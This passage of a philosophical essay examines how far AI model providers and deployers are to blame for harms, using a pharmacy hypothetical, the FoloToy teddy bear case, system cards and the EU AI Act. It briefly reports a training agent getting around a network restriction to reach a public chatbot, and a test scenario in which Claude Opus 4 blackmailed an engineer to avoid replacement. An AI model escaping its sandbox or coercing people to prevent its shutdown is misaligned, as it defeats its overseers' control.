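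Commercial pressure can lead a provider to choose badly, but the provider can usually still decide whether to release a model, even when competitors are releasing models every few weeks. OpenAI, for example, shelved Astra just before its annual conference for software developers, although it had already planned a launch date. This is a single case, and the company was already under scrutiny for other safety incidents, which may have made restraint easier.

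The reply could also attribute too much control to providers. If control over a release meant control over everything that followed from it, carmakers would control every crash involving their cars. Sartorio's principle avoids this result because it also depends on what the provider was aware of when it released the model.

A provider can also release a model gradually, starting with a small group of users. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would sometimes add a test phase for volunteers. A provider of an open-weight model can let a few outsiders test it before publication, but publishing the weights makes them available to anyone.

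A model can cause harm even if its provider has not released it. Mint reports that on 20 September 2026 an OpenAI agent in training, which was supposed to work offline, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI says this model was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. If such an agent does damage, the provider has no deployer to share the responsibility with.

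### Cutting off a customer: the talking bear

A provider that sells access through a paid interface in effect makes a release decision each time it accepts a customer, and it can later revoke that customer's access without affecting others. In November 2025, OpenAI revoked the access of FoloToy, a toy company in Singapore.

FoloToy sold a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that held spoken conversations, using GPT-4o by default. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, bought it along with three other AI toys. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reports that when researchers asked the bear where to find knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block and told them to ask an adult for help. It also gave likely places for pills, matches and plastic bags. In conversations lasting between ten minutes and an hour, it explained sexual practices in detail and brought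 up some that the researchers had not mentioned, including role play between teachers and students.

The researchers were adults who sometimes pressed the subject, and they think a child is unlikely to ask in the same way. The bear's answers also varied between conversations. So the tests showed that the bear could give such answers, but not how often children heard them.

OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation grows, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. A provider's training may therefore considerably reduce dangerous answers in the short exchanges that make up most use, but be less effective in long ones.

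Customers could use a web page to select models other than OpenAI's GPT-4o for the bear. The widely reported step-by-step instructions for lighting a match came from one of these, Mistral Large, made by the French company Mistral. OpenAI could not have prevented that answer by changing GPT-4o.

When PIRG asked about children's products before publishing, OpenAI pointed to its usage policies, which require customers to keep minors safe. It said it gave companies some tools for detecting harmful content and monitored its services for violations. PIRG's report appeared on 13 November, and OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day later, according to Ars Technica's *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. A spokesperson, Gaby Raila, told NPR that FoloToy had violated OpenAI's policies (Michigan Public, 2025). It is unclear whether OpenAI's monitoring had missed the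 conversations or nobody had acted on them. Either way, OpenAI had the power to cut FoloToy off before the report appeared.

FoloToy stopped selling all its toys, as Futurism reported, and announced a safety audit. It later told Fox News that it was the only one of the three toy companies in PIRG's review to suspend sales, and that it had done so in the peak Christmas season. The suspension lasted about a week. In the meantime, the company had found another supplier. AFP noted that the company's website now described the bear as using a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

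It is harder to establish whether the bear regained access to OpenAI's models. In late November, Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that FoloToy's web page offered two versions of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1. Despite the headline, neither company confirmed that OpenAI had restored access. When PIRG returned to the question the following year, OpenAI said the access was still revoked, according to Landymore's *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*, although FoloToy still advertised GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have advertised a model it did not have, opened an account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models.

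Opening a new account would not have been difficult. PIRG tested the sign-up process at several providers and found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers meant to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then built a simulated teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

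A provider that does not know who its customers are cannot easily keep a banned one out. But this weakness is partly the provider's choice, because it can question applicants, as Anthropic does. An applicant who lied would then carry more of the blame. OpenAI says it also runs classifiers, programs that sort content automatically, to help keep customers from using its services to harm minors. With these classifiers and the power to suspend customers, OpenAI had considerable control over whether FoloToy's bear used GPT-4o, but almost none over whether FoloToy switched to another company's model.

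### Open weights, where control ends at release

Publishing a model's weights is a deliberate decision, and the provider controls it as fully as any other release. Buytaert points out in *Responsibility follows control* that the provider cannot then recall the copies or ensure that its safeguards remain in place. If OpenAI had published the weights of the flattering GPT-4o, it could have restored the earlier version in ChatGPT within a day, but people who had downloaded the faulty version would still have had it.

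The provider of an open-weight model keeps some influence after release, but it has to rely on other people to act. Buytaert describes how the Drupal project deals with a security flaw in code that anyone can copy. Its security team keeps the report private while it prepares a fix, then publishes an advisory and tells site owners to upgrade. A model provider could likewise publish a warning and a corrected version, and ask a site that distributes the files, such as Hugging Face, to restrict access to the old version.

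The reply that providers control the release still seems to hold. The provider chose a form of release that it could not undo, so its later inability to act resembles that of a person who chose to get drunk. If anything, the provider should take more care in deciding whether to publish, because it will not be able to correct the released model later.

Giving up control is often reasonable, as when a manufacturer sells a hammer. Buytaert favours open weights partly because they protect competition and keep organisations from depending on a few providers whose infrastructure they cannot inspect. Such reasons may justify releasing a model, but they do not affect whether the provider controlled the decision to release it.

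A provider might add that people could have got a similar model elsewhere. Buytaert includes this comparison in his test for whether a government should block a release, where it makes sense because blocking one of several equally dangerous models may achieve little. It is less promising as a defence based on lack of control. If Jones is responsible despite Black, as Frankfurt thinks, the existence of other models does not show that the provider lacked control over publishing this one.

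The case for holding an open-weight provider responsible is weaker when somebody else has changed the model. After fine-tuning, the disposition that leads to a harm may not be one the provider trained, and the original release may have contributed little beyond a starting point. If the copy is unaltered, the provider shaped the disposition and chose to release it, just as it would have done with a paid interface. After release, however, an open-weight provider can only choose whether to warn people and offer them something better. A provider that still runs the model also chooses, each week, whether to leave a known fault in place, and leaving it there can be blameworthy even if the release was not.

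### The pharmacy's provider

The provider in the pharmacy case sells access through an interface, so it has some control over training, release and continued access. Further training might reduce the share of insistent patients the model gives in to from 3% to 1%, which would lower the expected number of dangerous answers from 60 a year to 20. It might also create a new problem, such as a model that rejects a patient's accurate account of what her doctor told her. The provider would have to test for that, and could keep the old version if the new one turned out worse.

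The provider had the 3% figure before release. It could have delayed the release, told its customers the figure, or sold access for medical products only after a further check. None of these choices required the provider to control what the model would say to any particular patient.

After release, its control depends on how quickly it acts. Suppose it replaces the model with the improved one after three months, in response to a complaint. The expected number of dangerous answers for the year is then

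60 × 3/12 + 20 × 9/12 = 30

If it waits until the end of the ninth month, the number is

60 × 9/12 + 20 × 3/12 = 50

The extra 20 answers come from the six months' delay. The provider could also cut the pharmacy off, which would stop its own model from giving the pharmacy's patients dangerous answers. But the pharmacy might connect its assistant to another company's model, as FoloToy seems to have done, and that model might produce dangerous answers more often or less often.

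If the provider had published the weights, the improved model would help only if the pharmacy installed it. A pharmacy that missed the announcement would keep giving about 60 dangerous answers a year, and the provider could do little except repeat the announcement.

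## What providers can foresee: kinds of harm and particular harms

The pharmacy's provider could have delayed the release or told its customers about the 3%. Whether it was wrong to do neither depends on what it could foresee. It could foresee that a model that gives in to insistent patients would eventually mislead one, though not which patient or about which tablet. Philosophers disagree about whether this general kind of foresight is enough.

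### Exact kinds and general kinds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the dispute over how specifically a person must foresee a harm with the case of John, who starts a treadmill and causes Mary to break her arm. It cites Michael Zimmerman and Vargas, in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), as holding the strict view that John must have believed an event of exactly the kind that occurred could result. On this view, he is to blame for the broken arm only if he thought Mary would or might break it. Fischer and Tognazzini, in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009), require only that John thought someone would or might get hurt, as do King, and Nelkin and Rickless.

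Even the strict view doesn't require John to foresee this fracture of this arm, because a broken arm is still a kind of event. Miller, in *Reasonable Foreseeability and Blameless Ignorance*, separates two questions: whether the agent must foresee the particular consequence or only its type, and whether the agent must actually foresee it or only be able to. A provider's plea that "we didn't know which patient" works only if agents must foresee particular consequences, a view Miller rejects as too demanding.

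Much of the argument concerns Vargas's example of Jeff, a middle manager. At 15, Jeff decided that girls liked jerks and set out to become one. Decades later, he lays off a group of long-serving employees rudely and insensitively, without noticing how he treats them. He seems to be to blame, but if he can no longer help being a jerk, his blame must go back to his decision at 15, when he could not have foreseen laying anyone off. Vargas concludes that philosophers must stop tracing responsibility back to earlier choices, refine the knowledge condition, or accept that people are responsible less often than they suppose.

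Fischer and Tognazzini reply by describing what Jeff did in three ways, from most to least specific: he fired those employees on that day in that manner; he fired some employees, somewhere, in a despicable manner because he was a jerk; and he treated some people badly because he was a jerk. No 15-year-old could foresee firing those particular employees, and it would be too much to expect Jeff to foresee firing anyone. But he could have foreseen treating people badly, and Fischer and Tognazzini think that was enough. People who choose to get drunk are likewise accountable for what they then do, although they don't know in advance what it will be.

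Vargas may not hold the strict view very firmly. His condition requires only that the outcome be reasonably foreseeable, and Fischer and Tognazzini point out that it doesn't specify how precisely the outcome must be described. They add that he more or less concedes the point in a footnote, where he suggests changing the story so that Jeff thinks he is becoming "cool". They don't think the change helps, since Jeff should still have expected that he might treat people badly. The same reply seems to apply to a company that rewards its model for pleasing users and thinks of this as making the model more helpful.

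Suppose a patient takes a double dose of a blood pressure tablet on the assistant's advice, faints and breaks a hip. The provider tested its model on simulated patients, so its staff presumably believed that the model might mislead real ones, but they probably never considered broken hips. On Zimmerman's view, the provider would not be to blame for the broken hip, though it could still be to blame for selling access to a model that it knew would mislead patients. On the general view, it could be to blame for the hip as well. Zimmerman's view has the odd consequence that the less a company thought about how wrong doses injure people, the fewer injuries it would be to blame for.

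If reasonable foreseeability is enough, it doesn't matter whether anyone at the provider thought about injuries. Miller objects to this standard. In one of his examples, Jon throws his brother's chocolate bar into the next garden, where a guard dog eats it and dies. Jon knew about the dog and knew that chocolate is bad for dogs, but he didn't connect the two facts. Miller thinks that if Jon was not to blame for failing to connect them, he has an excuse for the dog's death, even though he could have foreseen it. This objection matters for a provider that tests carefully and still misses a fault, but the pharmacy's provider had found the fault and measured it.

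Shabo (2014), in *More Trouble with Tracing*, thinks that Fischer and Tognazzini's reply may work for Jeff but depends on his having decided to become a certain way. Other people become callous gradually, without any moment when the risk should have been obvious to them. Shabo suggests that they might be to blame for the cumulative result even though they could not have foreseen it at any particular time. OpenAI's sycophantic update was somewhat similar, since it combined several changes that each looked beneficial. But a company decides on a particular day to release the combination, and it can ask then what the changes do together, even if no single change gave it reason to worry.

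### How general a description can become

A cutlery firm knows that some of its knives will cut fingers and that a few may kill. If foreseeing that someone would get hurt were always enough, the firm would meet the epistemic condition for every one of these injuries, and the makers of nearly all other products would meet it for the injuries their products cause.

Fischer and Tognazzini consider a version of this worry. Almost anyone could predict that they will one day offend someone without meaning to. Fischer and Tognazzini are inclined to accept that people are responsible for such offences, but say they may not be blameworthy for them. Miller notes that Fritz has argued that there is no good reason to separate responsibility for wrongdoing from blameworthiness in this way. Fischer and Tognazzini do not try to settle what a person must foresee to be blameworthy. They also say that a bare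 possibility cannot be enough, but leave open how probable a harm must be.

For more than a century, critics have complained that courts can describe virtually any consequence as foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending on how they tell the story (Witt and Savige, 2023, *Foreseeability Conventions*). A California court remarked in 1989 that "there are clear judicial days on which a court can foresee forever". *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, by Cecil Abungu, predicts that in AI cases injured people will describe the risk in general terms, while companies will point to the exact chain of events.

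One way to limit this is to ask what the foresight would have given someone reason to do. If the 15-year-old Jeff could foresee treating people badly, he had a reason not to become a jerk, and foreseeing that those people would be employees would have added little to that reason. If the cutlery firm knows only that people cut themselves, it can do little about it except sell blunt knives. If it learns that the handle of one model snaps, it can redesign the handle. On this test, a description can leave out any detail that makes no difference to the precautions, but it is too general if it leaves out what makes a precaution necessary.

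| Description of the harm | Can the provider foresee it? | What it could do about it |
|---|---|---|
| This patient doubles this dose today | No | Nothing aimed at this patient |
| Patients who have missed a dose insist that doubling the next one is safe, and the model agrees | Yes, if it considers how patients use medicines | Train and test the model on questions about missed doses |
| Patients act on false claims about medicines that the model has accepted | Yes, from its own tests | Train the model to give in less, and tell customers about the 3% |
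| Someone gets hurt after reading something the model wrote | Yes, as can the publisher of a cookbook | Little, short of withdrawing the model |

The two middle descriptions are the useful ones. The test doesn't give a sharp boundary, and what a person should foresee also depends on where they are. Fischer and Tognazzini discuss a mother, Paulina, whom some people might hold responsible for failing to do more to save her son from an alligator. They think any inclination to blame her comes from her being in Florida, where visitors should know something about the wildlife. If the alligator had turned up in Manhattan, it would be even clearer that she was not responsible. Similarly, a provider that sells to pharmacies should think about missed doses, whereas one that serves only advertising agencies has less reason to.

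### Ten million conversations

Large numbers can make a harm almost certain even when each conversation is very safe. Suppose that one conversation in a million goes badly and that ten million conversations take place in a year. If p is the chance that a conversation goes badly and n is the number of conversations, then

expected number of bad outcomes = n × p = 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

chance of at least one = 1 − (1 − p)^n ≈ 1 − e^(−10) ≈ 99.995%

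The second calculation assumes that the conversations are independent and equally risky. On the same assumptions, there would be about a 96% chance of between 4 and 16 bad outcomes. A faulty update could break the independence assumption by affecting thousands of conversations at once.

The provider can therefore be nearly certain that some conversations will go badly without knowing which ones. Each conversation still has only a one-in-a-million chance of going badly. If the provider predicted that every conversation on the list would go well, it would be right about nearly all of them, but it would also know that the list probably contained about ten exceptions. The lottery paradox is a similar puzzle, in which it seems reasonable to believe of each ticket that it will lose, although one of them must win. Greater certainty about the total would not help the provider pick out a conversation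 that was going to go badly, because that would require information about the conversation itself, such as what the patient was about to type.

Blame doesn't seem to require this knowledge. An employee who watched a live conversation go wrong and did nothing might be guilty of something worse, or at least different. But most precautions available to a provider reduce p for everyone, so the provider doesn't need to know whom they will protect. Carelessness is judged in a similar way under American negligence law. Abungu repeats Jonathan Cardi's example of two friends who drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They owe different damages but were equally negligent, because they exposed other people to the same range of dangers.

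Near-certainty isn't sufficient for blame either. A railway with ten million passengers and the same risk per journey would also expect ten bad outcomes, and it might be very well run. Suppose the provider halves p. It now expects five bad outcomes instead of ten, but the chance of at least one only falls from 99.995% to

1 − e^(−5) ≈ 99.3%

The improvement would be expected to spare five people, yet it would look nearly worthless if judged by the chance of at least one bad outcome. It makes more sense to ask whether the provider could have lowered the rate at a reasonable cost. A company with 1,000 conversations and the same p would expect to prevent only 0.0005 bad outcomes by halving p. If the improvement costs both companies the same, the larger company has a much stronger reason to make it.

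The pharmacy's provider doesn't know that its customer receives 2,000 risky questions a year, but it needs much less than that to be confident that harm is coming. If its customers brought it only 100 such questions between them, the chance of at least one dangerous answer would be

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95%

So the provider's ignorance of the pharmacy's figure is a poor excuse for doing nothing, unless it had good reason to think hardly any patients would ever use its model. The figure would still matter for deciding how urgent the problem was and how much to spend on it.

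### What providers learn about use

Providers know more about how people use their models than the argument for a gap suggests, at least when people use the providers' own products. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a method Anthropic uses to study conversations with its model Claude without staff reading them. Claude summarises each conversation, software groups similar summaries, and Claude describes each group, leaving out private details. The method drops groups with too few users before analysts see the results. In a test on artificial conversations with known topics, it recovered the topics with 94% accuracy.

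Anthropic used Clio, its tool for analyzing patterns of use, on a million conversations and found that more than 10% concerned web and mobile app development. Clio also exposed a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines. The pattern across these accounts broke Anthropic's rules, although no single conversation did. The company therefore learned about the kind of harm before any particular instance, and might never have discovered it by reading the conversations one by one.

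Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, used automated classifiers to sort more than a million conversations by topic, again without anyone reading the messages. About 5.7% of messages concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. Users were sending about 18 billion messages a week by July 2025, so if the share held, that would be

18,000,000,000 × 0.057 ≈ 1 billion messages a week

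Many of these must have been about exercise or skin cream. But OpenAI could hardly claim not to know that people asked ChatGPT about their health.

OpenAI has published figures on both how often suicide risk arises in ChatGPT conversations and how its model responds. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.15% of weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million of the 800 million weekly users OpenAI reported at the time. It also reported that an updated model behaved as the company wanted in 91% of test conversations about self-harm and suicide. Multiplying 1.2 million by the remaining 9% would not give the number of users who received an undesired response, because OpenAI chose difficult conversations for the test. Still, OpenAI had rough estimates of both numbers, whereas the pharmacy and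 its provider each have only one.

In August 2025, Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. Anthropic learned of these particular crimes too late to foresee them, but it could then foresee others of the same kind. Each such report weakens the provider's excuse that it could not have imagined such a use, and also weakens that excuse for other providers, since they can read the report.

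Providers know less about what happens in their customers' products than in their own. The ChatGPT study covered consumer accounts, not products that other companies had built through the paid interface. By default, OpenAI kept the content of requests sent through that interface for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and it let some customers arrange for it to store nothing. If the pharmacy had such an arrangement, the provider could not count the questions about missed doses in a year of past conversations. It would have to count them as they arrived or ask the pharmacy, and even complete transcripts would not show whether a patient took the tablets. Customers with medical records have good reasons to want nothing stored, so the arrangement may be worthwhile even though it limits what the provider can know.

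A provider of open weights receives no conversations from copies that other people run. It can count downloads, read published complaints and test the model itself. Rane's proposed duty to investigate and disclose applies only to creators of closed-source systems, who have the time, computing power and opportunity to learn how their systems behave. An open-weight provider has most of these before release, when it can test as thoroughly as anyone, but it has much less opportunity to learn what people later do with the model.

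### What system cards disclose

A system card is a document, usually published when a model is released, in which the provider describes how it tested the model and what it found. It is good evidence of what the provider knew at the time. In the card for GPT-5 (2025), OpenAI reported that the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052 on a test of sycophancy, where lower is better, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o. OpenAI also sampled replies to real users and estimated that sycophancy had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. After publishing these numbers, OpenAI could not plausibly deny knowing that the model still sometimes flattered people.

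Sometimes a system card shows that a company knew of a disposition but gives little evidence of how often it will affect users. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) described a fictional scenario in which the model learned that engineers were about to replace it and that the one responsible was having an affair. In one version, the model tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the 84% is not an estimate of how often users would encounter blackmail.

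The provider also chooses the tests. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the GPT-4o update, so an entirely honest card written that week could have left the problem out. A card can therefore show that a company knew about a danger, but a danger's absence from the card shows very little about whether the company could have known about it.

### Whether unpredictable errors excuse the provider

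The defence that specific errors cannot be anticipated has some force. Modern models are too complicated for anyone to predict their output in every situation. Abungu discusses several legal scholars who draw broad conclusions from this. Yavar Bathaee asks how a reasonable person could foresee what a system will do if its own builders can't. Yaniv Benhamou and Justine Ferland argue that if nobody can forecast all the ways an AI system might cause harm, nobody can know which precautions would be enough.

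Abungu replies that developers chose this unpredictability. Engineers define a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and ignore the rest. The engineer of a coffee machine, for instance, doesn't ask where the beans come from. Similarly, AI developers aim for accurate outputs and set aside whether anyone can follow how the system reaches them. They could use simpler methods whose steps people can inspect, such as decision trees, but they usually prefer more accurate and less transparent ones. When they train a model by rewarding good results, they also choose not to specify how it reaches them.

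Abungu considers three objections. The first is that opacity comes from the nature of complex systems rather than from anyone's choice. Abungu replies that building such systems is itself a choice, especially when the risks are known. The second is that companies invest heavily in understanding their models. Abungu regards this as a late attempt to fix a problem they created by putting performance first. The third is that everyone in the industry uses these methods, but courts have often held that a whole industry's custom can fall short of reasonable care.

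For many products, a provider can choose only between an opaque model and no model, which weakens the claim about choice. A decision tree, for example, could not hold a conversation with a patient about her medicines. But the argument does not depend on having a transparent alternative. A provider that chooses an opaque model knows at the time that the model will sometimes behave unexpectedly, so it can't later use surprise alone as an excuse. It can plan for unexpected behavior by testing more widely, releasing gradually and watching for complaints.

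This is still only very general foresight. Abungu would have courts treat any personal injury from the misuse, malfunction or misalignment of a developer's autonomous agent as foreseeable when they decide whether the developer owes people a duty of care. Misalignment here means behaviour that conflicts with what people intended. The test is meant to stop judges from dismissing cases too early, and it would be far too broad as a standard of blame. Juries would still decide whether the developer took reasonable care and whether it could have foreseen the specific harm. The proposal covers only American negligence law and agents that work with little or no human oversight.

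Rane offers a more discriminating standard, in which foresight depends on what the creators have investigated. People can predict each other fairly well because they have similar bodies and experiences and share much of their culture. This doesn't help them predict AI systems, which may learn something quite different from what they appear to have learned. One system seemed to recognise wolves but was detecting snow, because the wolves in its training photographs usually stood in snow. When Anthropic put Claude in charge of an office vending machine, Claude stocked cubes of tungsten, a heavy metal. Rane argues that because each model learns different things, only testing can reveal what a given model has learned, and that the creators of closed systems are best placed to test them.

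It would be unreasonable to expect anyone to predict that the model would buy tungsten. But someone who had tested it as a shopkeeper might well have predicted senseless purchases, and could have put a limit on orders. Such a limit works whatever the model buys. This partly answers Benhamou and Ferland, since a precaution can prevent many different errors without anyone having listed them.

Rane would count it in a creator's favour if independent testers had tried the model on a representative sample of its actual uses. A provider that doesn't know how its customers use the model would find such tests difficult to arrange, so usage studies are useful for choosing what to test as well as for counting conversations.

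The defence is much stronger when neither careful testing nor earlier incidents would have revealed that kind of harm. In Abungu's main example, an agent that schedules operations in a hospital gives a heart patient too low a priority, and the patient dies. The developer says the error came from an unforeseeable interaction between the agent's planning and the hospital's data. Even if the interaction was unforeseeable, making an urgent patient wait too long is the most obvious way a scheduling system could kill someone, and the developer could have tested for it without knowing what might cause it. The pharmacy's provider has even less of a defence, because it had already seen its model make the same kind of error with simulated patients.

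## What deployers know, and when their ignorance is blameworthy

The pharmacy might say that it didn't know how often its assistant gives in to insistent patients. The strength of that excuse depends on how hard the figure would have been to find, and on when ignorance excuses anyone, a question philosophers have debated since the 1980s.

### What deployers see and what they don't

A deployer usually knows who its users are, where they use the product and how a mistake could harm them. A pharmacy that deploys an assistant for its patients, for example, knows that many of them are old, which tablets are dangerous at double the dose, and how often patients insist on doubling it. It also hears complaints first. If a patient falls ill after following the assistant's advice, her family will ring the pharmacy, not a model company they may never have heard of.

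A pharmacy that deploys an assistant built on a foundation model usually doesn't know what data the provider trained the model on, how the weights produce an answer, how often the model fails, or whether the provider has recently changed it. Some of these gaps are more serious than others. It would be harsh to blame the pharmacy for not understanding the weights, since the provider doesn't fully understand them either, and few people who sell aspirin could explain how it works in the body. But the pharmacy needs some idea of the failure rate to decide whether the assistant should answer questions about doses.

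Most deployers have to judge a model by how it behaves. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), a summary of Stanford University's annual AI Index, reports that a paid interface was the most common form of release among the models the index tracked in 2025. Buyers who cannot see a model's training or design rely on its observed performance and documentation, so their own testing and monitoring matter more.

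### Testing from outside

The pharmacy could measure the failure rate without seeing the weights. Its staff could pose as patients who insist on doubling a dose, and count how often the model agrees. If the true rate is 3% and the attempts are independent, the chance that n attempts reveal nothing is

(1 − 0.03)^n

which is 54% for 20 attempts, 22% for 50 and 5% for 100. So a hundred attempts would very probably expose the fault, and twenty might well not.

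If the pharmacy made 100 attempts and saw no failures, it could rule out only failure rates above about 3%, with 95% confidence. A rate just below that would still mean nearly 60 dangerous answers a year. To rule out more than six a year, a rate of 0.3%, it would need about 1,000 attempts without a failure.

Choosing the right test questions is harder than asking enough of them. A tester who always accepts the first answer could run ten thousand tests without finding a fault that appears only when patients insist. Help Net Security notes that a system's output can vary with the wording of a request and with what came before it, which also makes faults hard to reproduce. Tests also go out of date, so last month's results would be a poor guide after an update like the one that made ChatGPT sycophantic, unless the pharmacy could stay on a fixed version.

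After launch the job becomes much easier, because the pharmacy has real conversations to read. About 167 patients would insist on a double dose in the first month:

2,000 ÷ 12 ≈ 167

167 × 0.03 ≈ 5 dangerous answers

A pharmacist who spent two minutes on each conversation could read them all in less than a working day, and would almost certainly find at least one dangerous answer. The pharmacy would have to tell patients that staff might read what they typed, and some patients would already have received bad advice. Still, the pharmacy could discover the problem with little effort. The researchers who found the faults in the Kumma bear had no special access either.

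### What providers publish

A deployer can also read what its provider discloses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the third and latest edition of an index that began in 2023, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their main models. A company earns a point for each of 100 indicators on which it discloses enough. The indicators cover the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power (34), the model and its release (30), and its use and effects (36). The pharmacy would care most about a few of them, such as whether the company published tests of the model's risks, advised customers on responsible use and kept a public log of changes.

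According to Stanford CRFM's project web page, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), researchers asked 23 companies to report on themselves and only 30% agreed, down from 74% the year before. For six of the companies they scored, the researchers gathered the information themselves, with help from an AI agent whose findings they checked by hand.

The companies averaged 40.69 points out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36. The overall average was 58 in 2024, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the researchers changed the criteria for 2025 and made several indicators stricter. The fall may therefore partly reflect a harder test.

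Companies often publish evaluation results, but seldom in enough detail for others to repeat the evaluations. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used. A model trained on the test questions can answer them from memory, so a high published score on a medical exam would give the pharmacy little evidence of how the model handles new questions. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model, such as its size and architecture.

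A company's total score is only a rough guide to what the pharmacy could learn. The index gives a point for disclosing carbon emissions as well as for disclosing risk tests. It also scores only what companies make public, and a provider might tell a paying customer more in private. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher than the rest. Wan and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect how much each company cares about transparency, and IBM's score of 95 makes it hard for other companies to argue that secrecy is unavoidable. So deployers are ignorant largely because their providers chose not to tell them things.

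### What European law makes providers tell

The EU's AI Act limits that choice. Under the Act, the pharmacy is a downstream provider because it builds somebody else's model into its own system. Article 53(1)(b), which Better Regulation reproduces, requires a model's provider to draw up documentation for such firms, keep it up to date and make it available. The European Commission's *Recital 101* page explains that these firms need to understand a model well to build it into their products and meet their own legal duties.

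*Annex XII Transparency information referred to in Article 53(1), point (b)*, on ai-act-law.eu, sets out the minimum contents. These include the tasks the model is meant to perform, the kinds of system it suits, the rules on acceptable use, the release date, and how the model works with other hardware and software.

The pharmacy would not learn about the 3% from these opening items. It might learn about it through the provider's general duty to explain the model's capabilities and limitations, but Gardhouse and colleagues think this duty is too vague. A provider could say that its model performs well on a wide range of tasks and add a few broad caveats, and the Act gives customers few ways to demand more detail. Article 53 also protects trade secrets and confidential business information. However, the file that the provider must keep for regulators has to include its evaluation results. A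 regulator could therefore ask for the 3%, while the pharmacy might learn only that the model sometimes makes mistakes.

The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) explains that the duty to inform downstream firms generally doesn't apply to models under a free and open-source licence. A deployer can inspect and test such a model more freely, but may not be entitled to an explanation from its provider.

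The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. RiskTemplate (2026), a site that publishes compliance guides, gives 2 August 2026 as the date fines begin, which can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million. The EU has since postponed its separate duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type.

A change the EU adopted in June 2026 comes closer to what the pharmacy needs. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, when a firm repurposes an existing AI system so that it becomes high-risk, the change requires the original provider to tell the firm about the system's known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. But the provider is exempt if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use. It is also unclear whether the change would help the pharmacy, which connects to a model rather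 than repurposing a finished system.

### Benighting acts and the regress argument

Suppose one manager at the pharmacy decided to launch the assistant without testing it. (Whether a whole company can know something is a separate question.) He doesn't know that it misleads patients, so he doesn't knowingly harm them, but he might be to blame for not knowing.

In a 1983 paper, Holly Smith called an earlier act or omission of this kind a benighting act. It leaves the agent without the true belief that would have shown them their later conduct was wrong. In the treadmill example, John's benighting act might be throwing away the gym's instruction booklet unread. The manager's is launching without a test. If he is to blame for that, he may also be to blame for the dangerous answers that follow, but only derivatively.

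Michael Zimmerman argued in 1997 that this way of explaining blame leads to trouble, and Gideon Rosen defended a similar argument in 2004. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it at length. In outline:

1. Someone who does wrong in ignorance is to blame only if they are to blame for being ignorant.
2. People cannot decide at will what to believe, so they can be to blame for their ignorance only through a benighting act.
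3. A benighting act is like any other act. Someone is directly to blame for it only if they were aware, at the time, that it was wrong.
4. If they were not aware of that, they committed the benighting act in ignorance too, and step 1 applies again.
5. So anyone who is to blame for anything must at some point have done something while consciously believing that it was wrong, all things considered.

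Philosophers call acting against one's own better judgment akrasia. The manager's case shows how far back one may have to look to find it. He didn't test the assistant because he didn't realise that such products need testing. He didn't realise this because he had skipped a training day, and he skipped it because he thought it was about the new tills. Unless at some point in this sequence he thought he ought to do something and then didn't do it, he is not to blame for any of the dangerous answers.

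The argument also covers moral ignorance. If the manager knew the assistant was untested but believed launching it was acceptable because every other pharmacy did the same, steps 1 to 4 would apply to that belief.

Zimmerman and Neil Levy think that knowing wrongdoing of the required kind is rare, particularly among benighting acts, so most of the blame people assign is a mistake. Rosen's conclusion differs slightly, in that he stresses how hard it is to tell whether akrasia has occurred. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his comparison with ordinary weakness of will, in which someone who first judges that they should act loses confidence and persuades themselves that the easier course is just as reasonable. A manager who means to arrange a test but later decides that the sales demonstration was reassuring enough may be an example. If Rosen is right, outsiders would find it very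 hard to distinguish this manager from one who skipped the test while still believing that he shouldn't.

### Beliefs in the background

Most philosophers reject the argument, since it would excuse nearly everyone. On the mildest reply, wrongdoers are blameworthy only if they believe they are doing wrong, but they need not be thinking about it at the time. In Ishtiyaque Haji's example, Tara drinks a third gin and tonic. She believes that getting drunk is wrong, and she seems blameworthy even though the thought doesn't cross her mind as she drinks. Similarly, the manager may have believed for years that anything a pharmacy tells patients needs checking, without thinking of it on launch day.

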